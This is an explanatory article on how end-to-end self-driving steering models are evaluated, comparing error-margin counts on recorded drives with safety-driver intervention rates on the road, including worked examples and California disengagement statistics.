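# Steering-error counts on recorded drives and human interventions on the road as measures of self-driving safety

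## Steering models and the two ways of testing them

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that turns camera or other sensor input directly into a steering command or a planned path. Conventional self-driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, locate the car, plan its route and control it, and engineers can test each module separately. An end-to-end model has no intermediate results to test, so its developers have to judge its final steering output. They can compare the model's steering angle with a human's on recorded drives and count the frames on which it misses by more than a set margin, or they can let the model steer a car and count how often the person behind the wheel has to take over. The first method is cheap and gives the same result every time, while the second needs a car, a road and a person, and its result depends partly on that person. The two methods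 can rank the same two models differently, which matters to anyone who must decide from test results whether a car may go on the road.

The approach goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small network that steered a car on public roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA returned to it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), using a far larger network called DAVE-2. Their set-up is good to learn from because it is so simple.

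### Training by imitation

Three cameras behind the windshield of NVIDIA's test car filmed the road while a person drove, and a computer recorded the driver's steering from the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic parts. Each training example pairs one image with one number, the steering at that instant. By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames a second, and raised the proportion of frames showing curves to counter a bias towards driving straight.

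To train the network, software feeds it an image, compares the steering value that comes out with the human's, and adjusts the network's internal weights so that the gap shrinks. It repeats this over the whole collection. The quantity it tries to make small is called the loss. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, write the procedure as

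θ* = arg min<sub>θ</sub> Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ, cᵢ, θ), aᵢ )

Here oᵢ is the i-th image, aᵢ the demonstrator's steering, F the network, θ its weights, ℓ the loss on a single frame, and cᵢ a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". A model that only follows its lane doesn't need the command, but at a junction the same image may be paired with a left turn on one drive and a right turn on another. For the loss, NVIDIA's team used the squared difference between the network's steering and the demonstrator's, which gives large errors extra weight. Other groups use the absolute difference.

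The formula measures how closely the network's steering matches the demonstrator's in each frame, using images recorded while the demonstrator drove, so the network's steering never moves a car. NVIDIA's team knew that a network trained only on images from the middle of the lane has no examples of how to return there, and that the car would slowly drift off the road. They added images that appear to come from a car that is off-centre or at an angle, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

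In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022), Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues trained a slightly modified version of an NVIDIA network on about 460 km of human driving, mostly on the narrow gravel roads of Rally Estonia. Like DAVE-2, their network produces only steering. During road tests, the car drove at 80 per cent of the speed recorded from a human driver on the same route, and the person in the car took over whenever another vehicle approached. Results from such models can help show whether a car can follow a road, but not whether it would brake for a pedestrian.

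### What "steering angle" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different quantities, and a margin stated in one does not carry over to another.

The steering-wheel angle is how far the driver has turned the wheel in the cabin. It is easy to record, and Tampuu and colleagues used it as their label. The road-wheel angle is how far the front wheels have turned. In most passenger cars, the steering wheel turns between 12 and 20 degrees for each degree at the road wheels, and this steering ratio differs between cars. *Enhancing Steering Estimation with Semantic-Aware GNNs* (2025) uses a road-wheel angle computed from the car's speed and rate of turn.

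The third quantity, the inverse turning radius, is the curvature of the car's path, which equals 1/r on a circle of radius r. Bojarski and colleagues chose it so that their labels would not depend on the geometry of a particular car. They preferred 1/r to r because r becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) made the same conversion for recordings from Volvo, on the grounds that nearly every car model translates steering-wheel angle into wheel angle differently.

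A simplified description of a car, the kinematic bicycle model, connects the last two. As *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) sets it out, the curvature of the path equals the tangent of the road-wheel angle divided by the wheelbase, the distance between the axles:

1/r = tan(δ) / L

The formula holds at low speed when the tyres do not slip. We can use it to calculate what a five-degree margin amounts to. The table assumes a wheelbase of 2.7 m, a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a car that should be going straight at 30 km/h.

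| Where the 5-degree error lies | Error at the road wheels | Path the car follows | Sideways drift after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 0.33 degrees | Circle of about 460 m radius | About 7 cm |
| Road wheels | 5 degrees | Circle of about 31 m radius | About 1.1 m |

A five-degree error at the steering wheel is hardly noticeable after one second, while a five-degree error at the road wheels puts the car across the line. In the road tests by Tampuu and colleagues, the models' average error on matching recordings was between about four and ten degrees at the steering wheel. Many of those frames would therefore fail a five-degree margin measured at the steering wheel. Very few would probably fail a five-degree margin measured at the road wheels, which equals 75 degrees at the steering wheel with a 15:1 steering ratio. Readers who find "error above five degrees" in a test report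 need to know which angle the testers meant to interpret the number.

Even in a single car, a fixed margin at the steering wheel corresponds to different path errors in town and on a motorway. At higher speeds the tyres slip, so the driver has to turn the wheel further for the same curve. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) allows for this with a term that grows with the square of the speed. The angle the wheels take also differs slightly from the angle a model commands. In later road tests with the Estonian data, *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) reports that the measured wheel angles usually changed more smoothly than the commands, because the steering motors smooth the commands out.

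### One bend, tested twice

Suppose a human drives through a gentle left-hand bend 30 metres long at 36 km/h, holding the steering wheel at 30 degrees. A camera records ten frames a second, or one per metre. A model trained on other roads then gets the same bend and outputs 24 degrees for the first frame.

In the test on recordings, software compares the model's steering angle of 24 degrees with the human's 30 and records an error of six degrees. If the margin is five degrees, the frame counts as a miss. The software then discards the model's angle, and the second frame shows the road from the place the human reached by steering 30 degrees, as though the model had made no mistake. If the model falls six degrees short in every frame, the bend produces 30 misses with a five-degree margin and none with an eight-degree margin. Repeating the test with the same model and recording gives the same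 count.

On the road, the model's 24 degrees go to the steering motor. The car turns a little less tightly than the human did, and after one metre it is about a millimetre further out. The camera takes the next image from this new position. If the model keeps falling short by six degrees, the car in the table above would be half a metre wide of the human's path after 20 metres and nearly 1.2 metres wide at the end of the bend. On a narrow gravel road with a ditch, a human would have taken over by then.

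But the model may not keep steering too little. The outer edge of the road shifts in each new image, and a model that responds well will steer harder and hold the car a few centimetres from the human's line. Another model with the same six-degree error on the recording may respond badly and turn the wrong way. Testing on the recording can't distinguish the two models, because it contains only images from positions the human occupied. Engineers use the term covariate shift for the change in a model's input once its own steering determines where the car is.

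Offline evaluation, also called open-loop or off-policy evaluation, compares the model's steering with recorded driving. Online evaluation, also called closed-loop or on-policy evaluation, lets the model steer a simulated or real car. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) gives the basic reason for preferring online evaluation, which is that every scene a driver meets depends on the driver's earlier actions, including mistakes. The paper also says that safety confines online evaluation to simulation, but that claim is too strong, because NVIDIA and the Estonian group both tested their models on real roads with a person ready to take over.

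Cost is the more common obstacle to road testing. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) points out that testing each small improvement on the road is expensive and that putting experimental models into traffic is dangerous. It lists several models that their developers had tested only offline. It also questions using the human driver's steering angle as the standard of correctness, because there may be several equally good ways to take a bend and the recording holds only one. A more recent survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends treating offline scores as auxiliary indicators and not as final evidence of driving quality.

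### The safety driver

A safety driver watches the system in a test car and takes control when they judge it necessary. Each takeover is called an intervention. The term disengagement, common in regulatory reports, also includes cases in which the system itself hands control back. To compare models, testers often divide the distance driven by the number of interventions. One of the Estonian camera models covered about 8.5 km with two interventions, or 4.2 km per intervention.

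An intervention depends on human judgement. Tampuu and colleagues told their safety driver to take over on perceiving danger, and the system registered an intervention when the driver applied force to the steering wheel. No instrument established whether the car would otherwise have left the road. The count therefore depends on the driver's caution and on the test conditions. The team tried running at the full speed of the human recording but stopped because it was too dangerous with the weaker models.

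A road test with a safety driver tests supervised driving, even if the manufacturer intends to remove the driver later. In a supervised system, a human at the controls watches the road and takes over when needed, so the safety of the trip depends on the model and the human together. In a driverless system, nobody in the car is ready to take over, so the system must either cope with its own mistakes or bring the car safely to a stop. Because a safety driver's takeover cuts the error short, the test doesn't show whether the car would have recovered.

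On a typical drive in New Jersey, NVIDIA's DAVE-2 steered for about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The remaining 2 per cent amounts to about 72 seconds in an hour. Those seconds are a nuisance when an attentive person is at the wheel, but a driverless car would have to handle them without help.

### The question

Suppose model A makes fewer large steering errors than model B on the same recordings. Will A also need fewer takeovers on the road? And can a certifier (the authority or testing body that decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to use) rely on that?

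A model with low steering error on recorded drives may not drive well. Codevilla and colleagues tested two models with similar prediction errors in a simulated town, and one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. This one comparison shows that the offline score can fail, but not how often, and the consequences of failure depend on who uses the score. A developer with ten candidate models and time to road-test three can benefit from a score that is right more often than not, because the road test will expose the bad choices. A certifier who accepted the score in place of a road test would have no later test to catch its errors.

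Many current models output a planned path instead of a steering angle, and a controller converts the path into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from angles to paths in detail. The same question arises for these models, with distance from the human's path in place of the steering error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines it using the published results of recent planners.

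## Counting steering errors beyond a margin on recorded drives

To produce a margin count, testers run the model on recordings not used in its training and calculate the share of frames in which its steering angle differs from the human driver's by more than the margin. Steering papers often report the share of frames inside the margin and call it accuracy, so an accuracy of 76 per cent means a margin count of 24 per cent.

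Let aᵢ be the human's angle in frame i, âᵢ the model's angle, N the number of frames and m the margin. The margin count, as a share of all frames, is

(1/N) Σᵢ [ |âᵢ − aᵢ| > m ]

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Two older measures use the same differences without a margin. The mean absolute error (MAE) is their average size, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares:

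MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |âᵢ − aᵢ|

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

### Ten frames, two models

The table shows steering-wheel angles, in degrees, for one second of an invented drive. The human drives straight for four frames and then takes a right-hand bend. Positive angles are to the right.

| Frame | Human | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
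| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 | 30 | 26 | 4 | 29 | 1 |
| 9 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 1 |

Both models have an MAE of 4 degrees. With a margin of 5 degrees, model A has no misses and model B has two, so A looks better. With a margin of 3 degrees, A misses on all ten frames and B still misses on two, so B looks better. With a margin of 20 degrees, they tie with no misses.

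All of these margins are valid. Model A is always slightly off, while model B is nearly perfect except for a fifth of a second at the start of the bend, and which of these errors the count penalises depends on the margin. A tester who sets the margin after seeing the errors can choose which model scores better. It is therefore safer to fix the margin beforehand or to publish the counts for several margins.

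### What the other formulas measure

The MSE of model A is 16 and that of model B is 52. Squaring gives large errors so much weight that two frames account for 512 of B's total squared error of 520. A high MSE can therefore come from a few bad moments or from constant mediocre steering, and you can't tell which from the MSE alone. The margin count measures how often the model misses, but it counts a miss of 6 degrees the same as one of 60.

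Codevilla and colleagues tried four further formulas. One multiplies each error by the car's speed vᵢ, because a steering mistake has a larger effect in a fast car:

(1/N) Σᵢ |âᵢ − aᵢ| vᵢ

Weighting a steering error by speed roughly measures how quickly the car would leave the human's path, but it is still a mild correction. If the error persists for one second, the sideways drift grows with the square of the speed. At four times the speed, the same error moves the car about sixteen times as far but counts only four times as much in the formula.

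All the measures so far treat each frame separately and drop the sign of the error. In the table, model A's errors on the straight alternate between right and left and would largely cancel out in a moving car, whereas its errors in the bend all point the same way. To capture this, Codevilla and colleagues add up the signed errors over a window of T further frames before taking the absolute value:

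(1/N) Σᵢ | Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ) vᵢ₊ₜ |, with t running from 0 to T

They reason that random errors make a car weave slightly around the right path, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. The tester has to choose T.

The quantized classification error labels each steering angle left if it is below −σ, right if it is σ or more, and straight otherwise. The score is the share of frames on which the model's angle and the human's get different labels. This makes sense if small deviations are harmless and the general direction is what matters. But with σ at 5 degrees, the measure counts no error when one steers 6 degrees right and the other 60, and it counts an error when one steers 4.9 degrees right and the other 5.1.

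The thresholded relative error replaces the fixed margin with one proportional to the human's angle:

(1/N) Σᵢ [ |âᵢ − aᵢ| > α |aᵢ| ]

With α at 0.1, the model may be 3 degrees off when the human steers 30 degrees, but only 0.2 degrees off when the human steers 2. The idea is that a given discrepancy matters less in a sharp turn. But on a straight road the margin shrinks to almost nothing, so the model fails on nearly every frame. This is probably why every model in the detailed comparison by Codevilla and colleagues exceeded the margin on at least 89 per cent of frames.

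Applied to the ten frames above, the formulas give the following results.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| MSE | 16 | 52 | A |
| Frames beyond 5 degrees | 0 | 2 | A |
| Frames beyond 3 degrees | 10 | 2 | B |
| Frames in the wrong class (σ = 5 degrees) | 0 | 1 | A |
| Frames beyond a tenth of the human's angle | 10 | 6 | B |

The formulas also differ in how well they predict driving, which only a test with a moving car can establish.

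### Choosing the margin

Wan, Song and Lu (2021), in *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control*, set their margin at 5 degrees. They argue that a model should have some tolerance because human drivers also deviate slightly. This justifies having a margin but doesn't explain why it should be 5 degrees. The LiVi-Set team, which produced one of the two collections of recordings they used, had chosen 6 degrees, so the two groups' accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

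Wan and colleagues preferred this count to NVIDIA's count of interventions because the latter does not show whether an error was 5 degrees or 15. Their measure has much the same limitation, since errors of 6 and 15 degrees each count as one miss.

A tester could instead derive the margin from how far the car may drift. If the most anyone would accept is 30 cm of sideways drift in one second, the car assumed in the previous section, with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, can have an error of about 20 degrees at the steering wheel at 30 km/h, but only about 1.25 degrees at 120 km/h, ignoring tyre slip. A fixed margin of 5 degrees would then be four times too strict at the lower speed and four times too lax at the higher one.

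Some teams state the margin as a fraction of a normalised steering range. For *OpenBot*, Müller and Koltun (2020) built a small wheeled robot for about 50 dollars, with a smartphone as its camera and computer. It steers by driving its left and right wheels at different rates, so its "steering angle" is the difference between two throttle values, each scaled from 0 to 1. Müller and Koltun counted a prediction as correct if this difference was within 0.1 of the human's. They also used a looser check of whether the model and the human steered in the same direction, and kept the version of the model with the best average on the two checks. They wanted looser measures because different sequences of actions can bring a robot to the same place, and a loss based on exact agreement penalises all but one of them. Even so, they found that these measures were only weakly linked to final driving performance.

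*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses a value of 0.1 differently. There it corresponds to 2.5 degrees and limits the average error over a whole scenario, so single frames may exceed it. In a ten-frame scenario, a model that is exactly right for nine frames and off by 20 degrees on the tenth passes, because its average error is 2 degrees.

### Margins as a test for faults

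Software engineers also use steering margins to look for faults in driving models. To test any program, they need a test oracle, a way to know the correct output for a given input. For steering in fog, there is usually no recorded human steering to serve as one. Engineers often get around this with metamorphic testing, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes as specifying how a given change to the input should affect the output. Adding fog to a picture does not change the shape of the road, so the model should steer about as it did before. The engineers must then decide how large a difference to accept.

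Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, altered recorded images in nine ways, among them brightness, blur, small rotations, rain and fog. They tested three high-ranking models from a steering competition run by Udacity, an online education company. They first considered requiring the same angle before and after the change, but a car can safely tolerate small variations, so this would raise many false alarms. A very wide margin would let real faults through. They settled on a rule that accepts the model's angle on an altered image, â′, if

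(a − â′)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here a is the human's steering angle for the original image, MSE is the model's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ is a number the tester sets. The margin grows with the model's usual error, so a less accurate model gets an easier test. The team measured an MSE of 0.10 for the model Epoch and 0.05 for the model Rambo, so Epoch's margin was about 1.4 times as wide as Rambo's.

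When Tian and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 10, the number of faults they counted fell from 6,133 to 63 in rain and from 9,018 to 2,801 in fog. At λ = 5, Rambo had 27 faults in rain, the fewest of the three models, and 4,112 in fog, by far the most. The team counted 6,339 faults at that setting across all kinds of alteration. They looked through the images and judged 130 of these to be false alarms, but they call this check subjective and approximate.

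Their rain consisted of lines drawn over the picture, and critics found it unrealistic. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, trained a network on video of real snow and heavy rain and used it to repaint Udacity's sunny recordings. Their new rule ignored the human driver's steering and counted a fault whenever the model's angle on the repainted image differed from its angle on the original by more than a fixed margin. They gave results for four margins but did not explain why they chose those values.

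| Model and weather | Beyond 10° | Beyond 20° | Beyond 30° | Beyond 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Unlike in the ten-frame example, the ranking is the same at every margin, with Rwightman the most consistent and Autumn the least. The margin still affects the size of the gap between models. In rain, for example, Chauffeur and Rwightman are almost level at 10 degrees but far apart at 40.

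These margins look very loose next to the 5 degrees of Wan and colleagues, though different units may explain some of the gap. Tian and colleagues give the largest angle in the Udacity data as 25 degrees to either side, measured at the road wheels. On that scale, a change of 40 degrees would turn the wheels from nearly full lock one way to nearly full lock the other, so Zhang and colleagues were probably using degrees at the steering wheel.

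The table counts faults by comparing each model with itself, so a model that always steered straight ahead would have none. A low count shows that the weather has little effect on a model's steering, but not that the steering was right. Rwightman had finished below both Autumn and Chauffeur in the Udacity competition.

### Choices that move the score

Even with the formula and margin fixed, testers can get quite different scores from the same model, depending on how they prepare the recordings.

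The share of straight road probably matters most. Cars go straight most of the time, and a model that always outputs zero is correct on every frame where the human's steering angle is within the margin. If those frames make up 80 per cent of the recording, the model scores 80 per cent without using any information about the road. Wan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained one network with four different loss functions. On LiVi-Set, the version trained on absolute error had the narrowest range of steering, with a standard deviation of 5.3 degrees against 13 to 16 for the others. It stayed close to zero in places where the human turned, yet it was within 5 degrees of the human's angle on 66.3 per cent of frames, better than two of the other versions and within a percentage point of the best.

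The team therefore reported the standard deviation of the predicted angles alongside the accuracy. When they later compared several designs, they did not choose the most accurate one because its predicted angles had the narrowest range. The standard deviation is not a reliable guide on its own either. On LiVi-Set, the version with the widest range had that range largely because it steered too far, and its accuracy was only 61.8 per cent.

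Scoring each type of road separately can show differences that are hard to see in the average. Codevilla and colleagues did this for three published models on a large collection of real dashboard video. These models choose between a few actions instead of giving a steering angle, so the score is the percentage of correct choices. On straight stretches, the weakest model was right 90.0 per cent of the time and the strongest 90.4 per cent. In turns, the figures were 32.4 and 50.7 per cent. These two models would score 84 and 86 per cent on a test set with nine straight frames for every turning frame, but 61 and 71 per cent on one with equal numbers of each.

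Balancing means choosing frames so that every range of steering angles has equal weight. Codevilla and colleagues balanced their training frames by sorting them into eight groups by angle and drawing equally from each. Balancing the test frames in the same way will expose a model that hardly turns. But the score is then no longer the share of ordinary driving on which the model agrees with a human, and it depends heavily on sharp turns, of which the recording may contain only a few.

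The frame rate affects the number of misses more than their share of all frames. If a model misjudges a bend for two seconds, it has 20 misses at ten frames a second and 60 at thirty. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so these misses are not separate mistakes, and a test with 100,000 frames may contain only a few hundred different bends. A statistical calculation that treats each frame as independent will make the result look far more certain than it is.

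Timing errors between the camera and steering records can also create misses. If the driver is turning the wheel at 60 degrees a second and the two records are a tenth of a second apart, a perfect model will appear to be wrong by 6 degrees and fail a 5-degree margin. Wan and colleagues note that the video and driving data were out of sync in the raw LiVi-Set recordings, so they used a smaller, cleaned-up version.

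A recording holds only one of several safe steering angles, and no margin fully corrects for this. Suppose a box is in the middle of a wide, empty road, and the human steers 20 degrees to the left to pass it. A model that steers 20 degrees to the right would also pass safely but has an error of 40 degrees, while a model that drives straight into the box has an error of only 20. MAE and MSE therefore score the collision as better, and a 5-degree margin counts one error for each model. A margin wide enough to accept the safe turn to the right would also accept the collision.

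### Errors in a planned path

For models that output a planned path, testers compare positions instead of angles. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned and human positions, (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖, where pₜ is the human's position at step t, p̂ₜ is the planned position and T is the number of steps. The final displacement error is the distance at the last step, ‖p̂_T − p_T‖. A plan that is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 m from the human's path at four successive steps has an average error of 0.5 m and a final error of 1.0 m.

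A margin can be added here too, for example by counting the plans that end more than two metres from where the human went. Metres are easier to relate to a lane than degrees, and the steering ratio no longer matters.

### The case against fixed thresholds

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, object to declaring a fault whenever the steering angle deviates by more than a set amount, and name DeepTest and DeepRoad among the examples. They argue that such thresholds ignore the driving task and so poorly indicate how well the car drives. An error that is harmless on a wide, slow road may put a car in the ditch on a narrow one, but the count is the same in both cases.

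For their alternative, they collected 126 measures of driving quality from 281 papers on human drivers. These included the distance from the lane centre, the number of line crossings and the variation in speed. They could calculate 26 of the measures in Udacity's driving simulator. They then asked 63 licensed drivers to watch simulator clips of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network and deliberately damaged copies of it, and to rate the driving from 1 to 5.

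The average distance from the lane centre matched the ratings best, with a correlation of −0.64 over all three tracks. Drives that strayed further from the centre tended to get lower ratings. The correlation for variation in steering angle was only −0.23, so people apparently judge a drive more by the car's position than by its steering. On a hilly track with narrow curves, however, variation in braking matched the ratings more closely than lane position did. Agreement among the raters was no more than fair, so these figures are rough.

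Jahangirova and colleagues then combined several measures into a test oracle that raises an alarm if any measure passes its threshold. They derived the thresholds from DAVE-2 and its damaged copies, and tested them on Chauffeur and 33 damaged copies of it, none of which crashed or crossed a line. With two measures, variation in braking and the largest distance from the lane centre, the oracle caught all 33, but it also raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the stretches of road that the undamaged Chauffeur drove. A single alarm was enough to count a damaged copy as caught, so the undamaged model would have failed by the same rule. A version with seven measures is more convincing because it raised no false alarms and still caught 24 of the 33.

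The results come from a simulator with one car on an empty road, and the oracle test used a single track. A more basic limitation is that a tester has to let the model steer to calculate these measures, because a recorded human drive shows how far the human strayed from the lane centre, not how far the model would have.

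## Counting human interventions on the road

When a model steers a car on a public road, testers usually count how often the safety driver takes over. Several human decisions affect this count, even though it looks simpler than the formulas for recorded drives. Testers then divide the distance driven by the count to get the distance per takeover.

### From a hand on the wheel to a number

When the safety driver sees something that worries them, they take over by turning the wheel, pressing the brake or pushing a button. The software then gives up control and logs the moment. To detect steering, a sensor measures the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and the software compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is low, a hand resting heavily on the wheel can trigger a takeover by accident. If it is high, the driver can nudge the car back towards the middle of the lane without the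 software logging it.

Some systems let the driver steer along with them. One is the production lane-keeping function that Witt, Raisch and colleagues used in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, a BMW study of how drivers react to steering errors. It gives way to small steering inputs. Testers with such a car have to decide whether to count a light correction as an intervention.

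After the drive, someone reviews the log and assigns each takeover a cause, and the testers decide which causes count. They also need a rule for takeovers only seconds apart, because a driver who hands control back too early and then takes over again will produce two entries for one incident.

Testers then work out the distance per intervention, or they calculate the share of time the model drove:

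Share of time driven automatically = T<sub>m</sub> / (T<sub>m</sub> + T<sub>h</sub>)

Here T<sub>m</sub> is the time the model steered and T<sub>h</sub> the time the human steered. This share depends on how long the driver keeps control after taking over. If the driver takes over ten times in an hour, the model's share is 99.2 per cent when the driver hands back control after three seconds each time and 91.7 per cent when the driver waits thirty seconds, even if the model made the same mistakes in both cases.

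### One drive, five rates

Suppose a lane-following model steers for 100 km on country roads, and control passes to the human 20 times.

| Why the human took control | Times |
|---|---|
| The car was heading off the road | 2 |
| The car came closer to the edge than the driver liked | 5 |
| Another vehicle approached on a narrow stretch | 6 |
| The route turned at a junction, which the model cannot handle | 5 |
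| The software lost the camera image and handed control back | 2 |

The distance per intervention depends on which of these the testers leave out.

| Counting rule | Interventions | Distance per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Every switch to manual control | 20 | 5 km |
| Leave out junctions | 15 | 6.7 km |
| Leave out other vehicles as well | 9 | 11.1 km |
| Leave out hand-backs by the software as well | 7 | 14.3 km |
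| Count only the cars heading off the road | 2 | 50 km |

Each rule is defensible. If the model wasn't built to turn at junctions, a takeover there doesn't measure how well it follows a lane. But the figure that includes those takeovers better describes what it would be like to own the car. If one team publishes 50 km between interventions and another publishes 5 km, a reader who assumes that they counted the same thing may be misled.

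Exclusions also change the share of time the model is steering. If the drive takes 150 minutes and the human steers for 15 of them, the model's share is 90 per cent. If 12 of those 15 minutes were spent on junctions and passing vehicles, and the testers leave them out, the share rises to 98 per cent. NVIDIA's figure for DAVE-2 depends on similar exclusions.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for safety and the hardest to establish. Testers must rely on the driver's opinion of whether the car was heading off the road or only came uncomfortably close, unless they replay the moment in software to estimate where the car would have gone.

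### What the safety driver adds to the count

Over 100 km, a model might come within 50 cm of the road edge eight times if nobody stopped it, and within 20 cm on two of those occasions. A cautious driver who takes over at 50 cm would record eight interventions, or one every 12.5 km, while a bolder driver who waits until 20 cm would record two, or one every 50 km. Nothing would have happened without six of the cautious driver's takeovers, but nobody can tell afterwards which six.

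If the public ranks companies by takeovers, they have an incentive to tell safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. This improves a company's figure but makes the test more dangerous, and the model stays the same.

Drivers also differ in how fast they react. Witt and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, at a recommended speed of 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with an urgent warning and once without. In the 18 drives with usable video, people took between 417 and 1,435 milliseconds to react. At that speed, a car travels about 13 to 43 metres in that time. People reacted significantly faster with the warning, but a network that outputs only a steering angle doesn't give one.

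Every driver brought the car back, though several had let one wheel cross the line. A log of interventions would have one entry for each driver, whether they caught the drift inside the lane or on the shoulder. Differences in reaction time matter more for errors that correct themselves. If a model veers for 0.9 seconds and then recovers, a driver who reacts in half a second records an intervention. A driver who needs 1.3 seconds sees the car straighten up and records nothing, which makes the model look better.

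A takeover can itself make a second intervention necessary. Some participants reacted very strongly, which was one reason the safety driver sometimes had to steady the car after they took over. Counting both interventions would count one steering error twice.

These times are best cases, because the study team triggered a drift only when the driver was paying attention. Witt and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who only watched an automated system became less aware of the situation or relied on the system too much. In a road test, a safety driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may miss an error that doesn't cause a crash, so it is never logged. This problem probably affects good models more than bad ones, since drivers have more reason to stop watching a good model.

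The log can miss a driver's help when the driver and the model steer the same way. If a safety driver with both hands on the wheel turns left into a bend just as the model does, the driver's hands meet little resistance, the force stays below the threshold for an intervention, and the log shows uninterrupted automated driving. Nobody can tell from the log whether the driver was following the wheel or leading it. If the driver was leading, the human was partly responsible for steering through the bend.

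*Analysis of human steering behavior differences in human-in-control and autonomy-in-control driving* (Mai, Julius and Mishra, 2024) suggests that it would be difficult to separate the two by comparing the driver's hand movements with how people normally steer. The researchers asked one participant to keep a simulated car in the middle of a motorway lane with confusing markings. In ten runs of 30 seconds, the participant's steering moved the car. In another ten, an automatic controller drove, and the software used the participant's steering only to work out where the car was relative to the lane.

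A formula for human steering predicted the participant's next steering angle well in all ten of the first runs, with errors that looked like random noise. It did not do so in any of the runs where the controller drove. One person on a straight road is weak evidence, and in a real test car the driver's hands do act on the wheel. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a supervisor's steering shows what the same person would have done while driving.

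### Easier routes

The count depends on the road as well as the model. A model might need one takeover per 10 km in town and one per 200 km on the motorway. On a 200 km test divided equally between the two, we would expect 10.5 takeovers, or 19 km per intervention. With 20 km in town and 180 km on the motorway, we would expect 2.9, or 69 km per intervention. The model is the same in both tests, so a developer could raise the figure just by choosing a route with more motorway.

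Developers often have reasons to test in harder places. Waymo (2019), the self-driving company that began at Google, explained that it looks for places that will challenge its cars, so disengagements will occur as it enters new territory or adds new skills. If a company keeps moving to harder streets, its disengagement rate may not fall even after a year of software improvements.

### California's disengagement reports

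The main public record of takeovers comes from California, where companies testing automated cars on public roads have had to report disengagements to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year since 2014. For the 2018 reports, according to The Robot Report, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode either because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Each company's own staff had to decide when safety "required" a takeover, and critics thought the definition was too vague and allowed companies to leave events out.

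For December 2017 to November 2018, 48 companies reported a total of about two million miles. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) and Stumpf's *Apple’s Semi-Autonomous Program Ranks Dead-Last in Human Intervention Statistics* (2019) give these averages.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 11,154 |
| Cruise (General Motors) | 5,205 |
| Nissan | 210 |
| Apple | 1.1 |

Waymo itself reported a slightly lower figure, 11,017 miles. Both figures are about ten thousand times Apple's, and the cars are unlikely to have differed by that much.

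Much of the gap comes from how Apple counted. In a letter to the DMV, reported by AppleInsider, Apple described its disclosures up to June 2018 as "over-inclusive". Between April 2017 and June 2018, its cars drove 24,604 miles with 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, or about three events per mile. From July, Apple disclosed only the events it classed as important. It recorded 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, which would have put Apple well ahead of Nissan.

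The published figure of 1.1 miles per disengagement appears to mix counts made under the two rules, and it describes neither period. Apple's cars drove almost 80,000 miles that year, according to Fortune (2021), which implies roughly 70,000 disengagements. The later period covers about 70 per cent of the distance but has 28 events, so nearly all the disengagements must come from the other 30 per cent.

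Stumpf counts 74,550 disengagements by all companies, an average of one every 27 miles. Apple alone accounts for more than 90% of them, so this industry average mostly reflects Apple's reporting policy over a few months.

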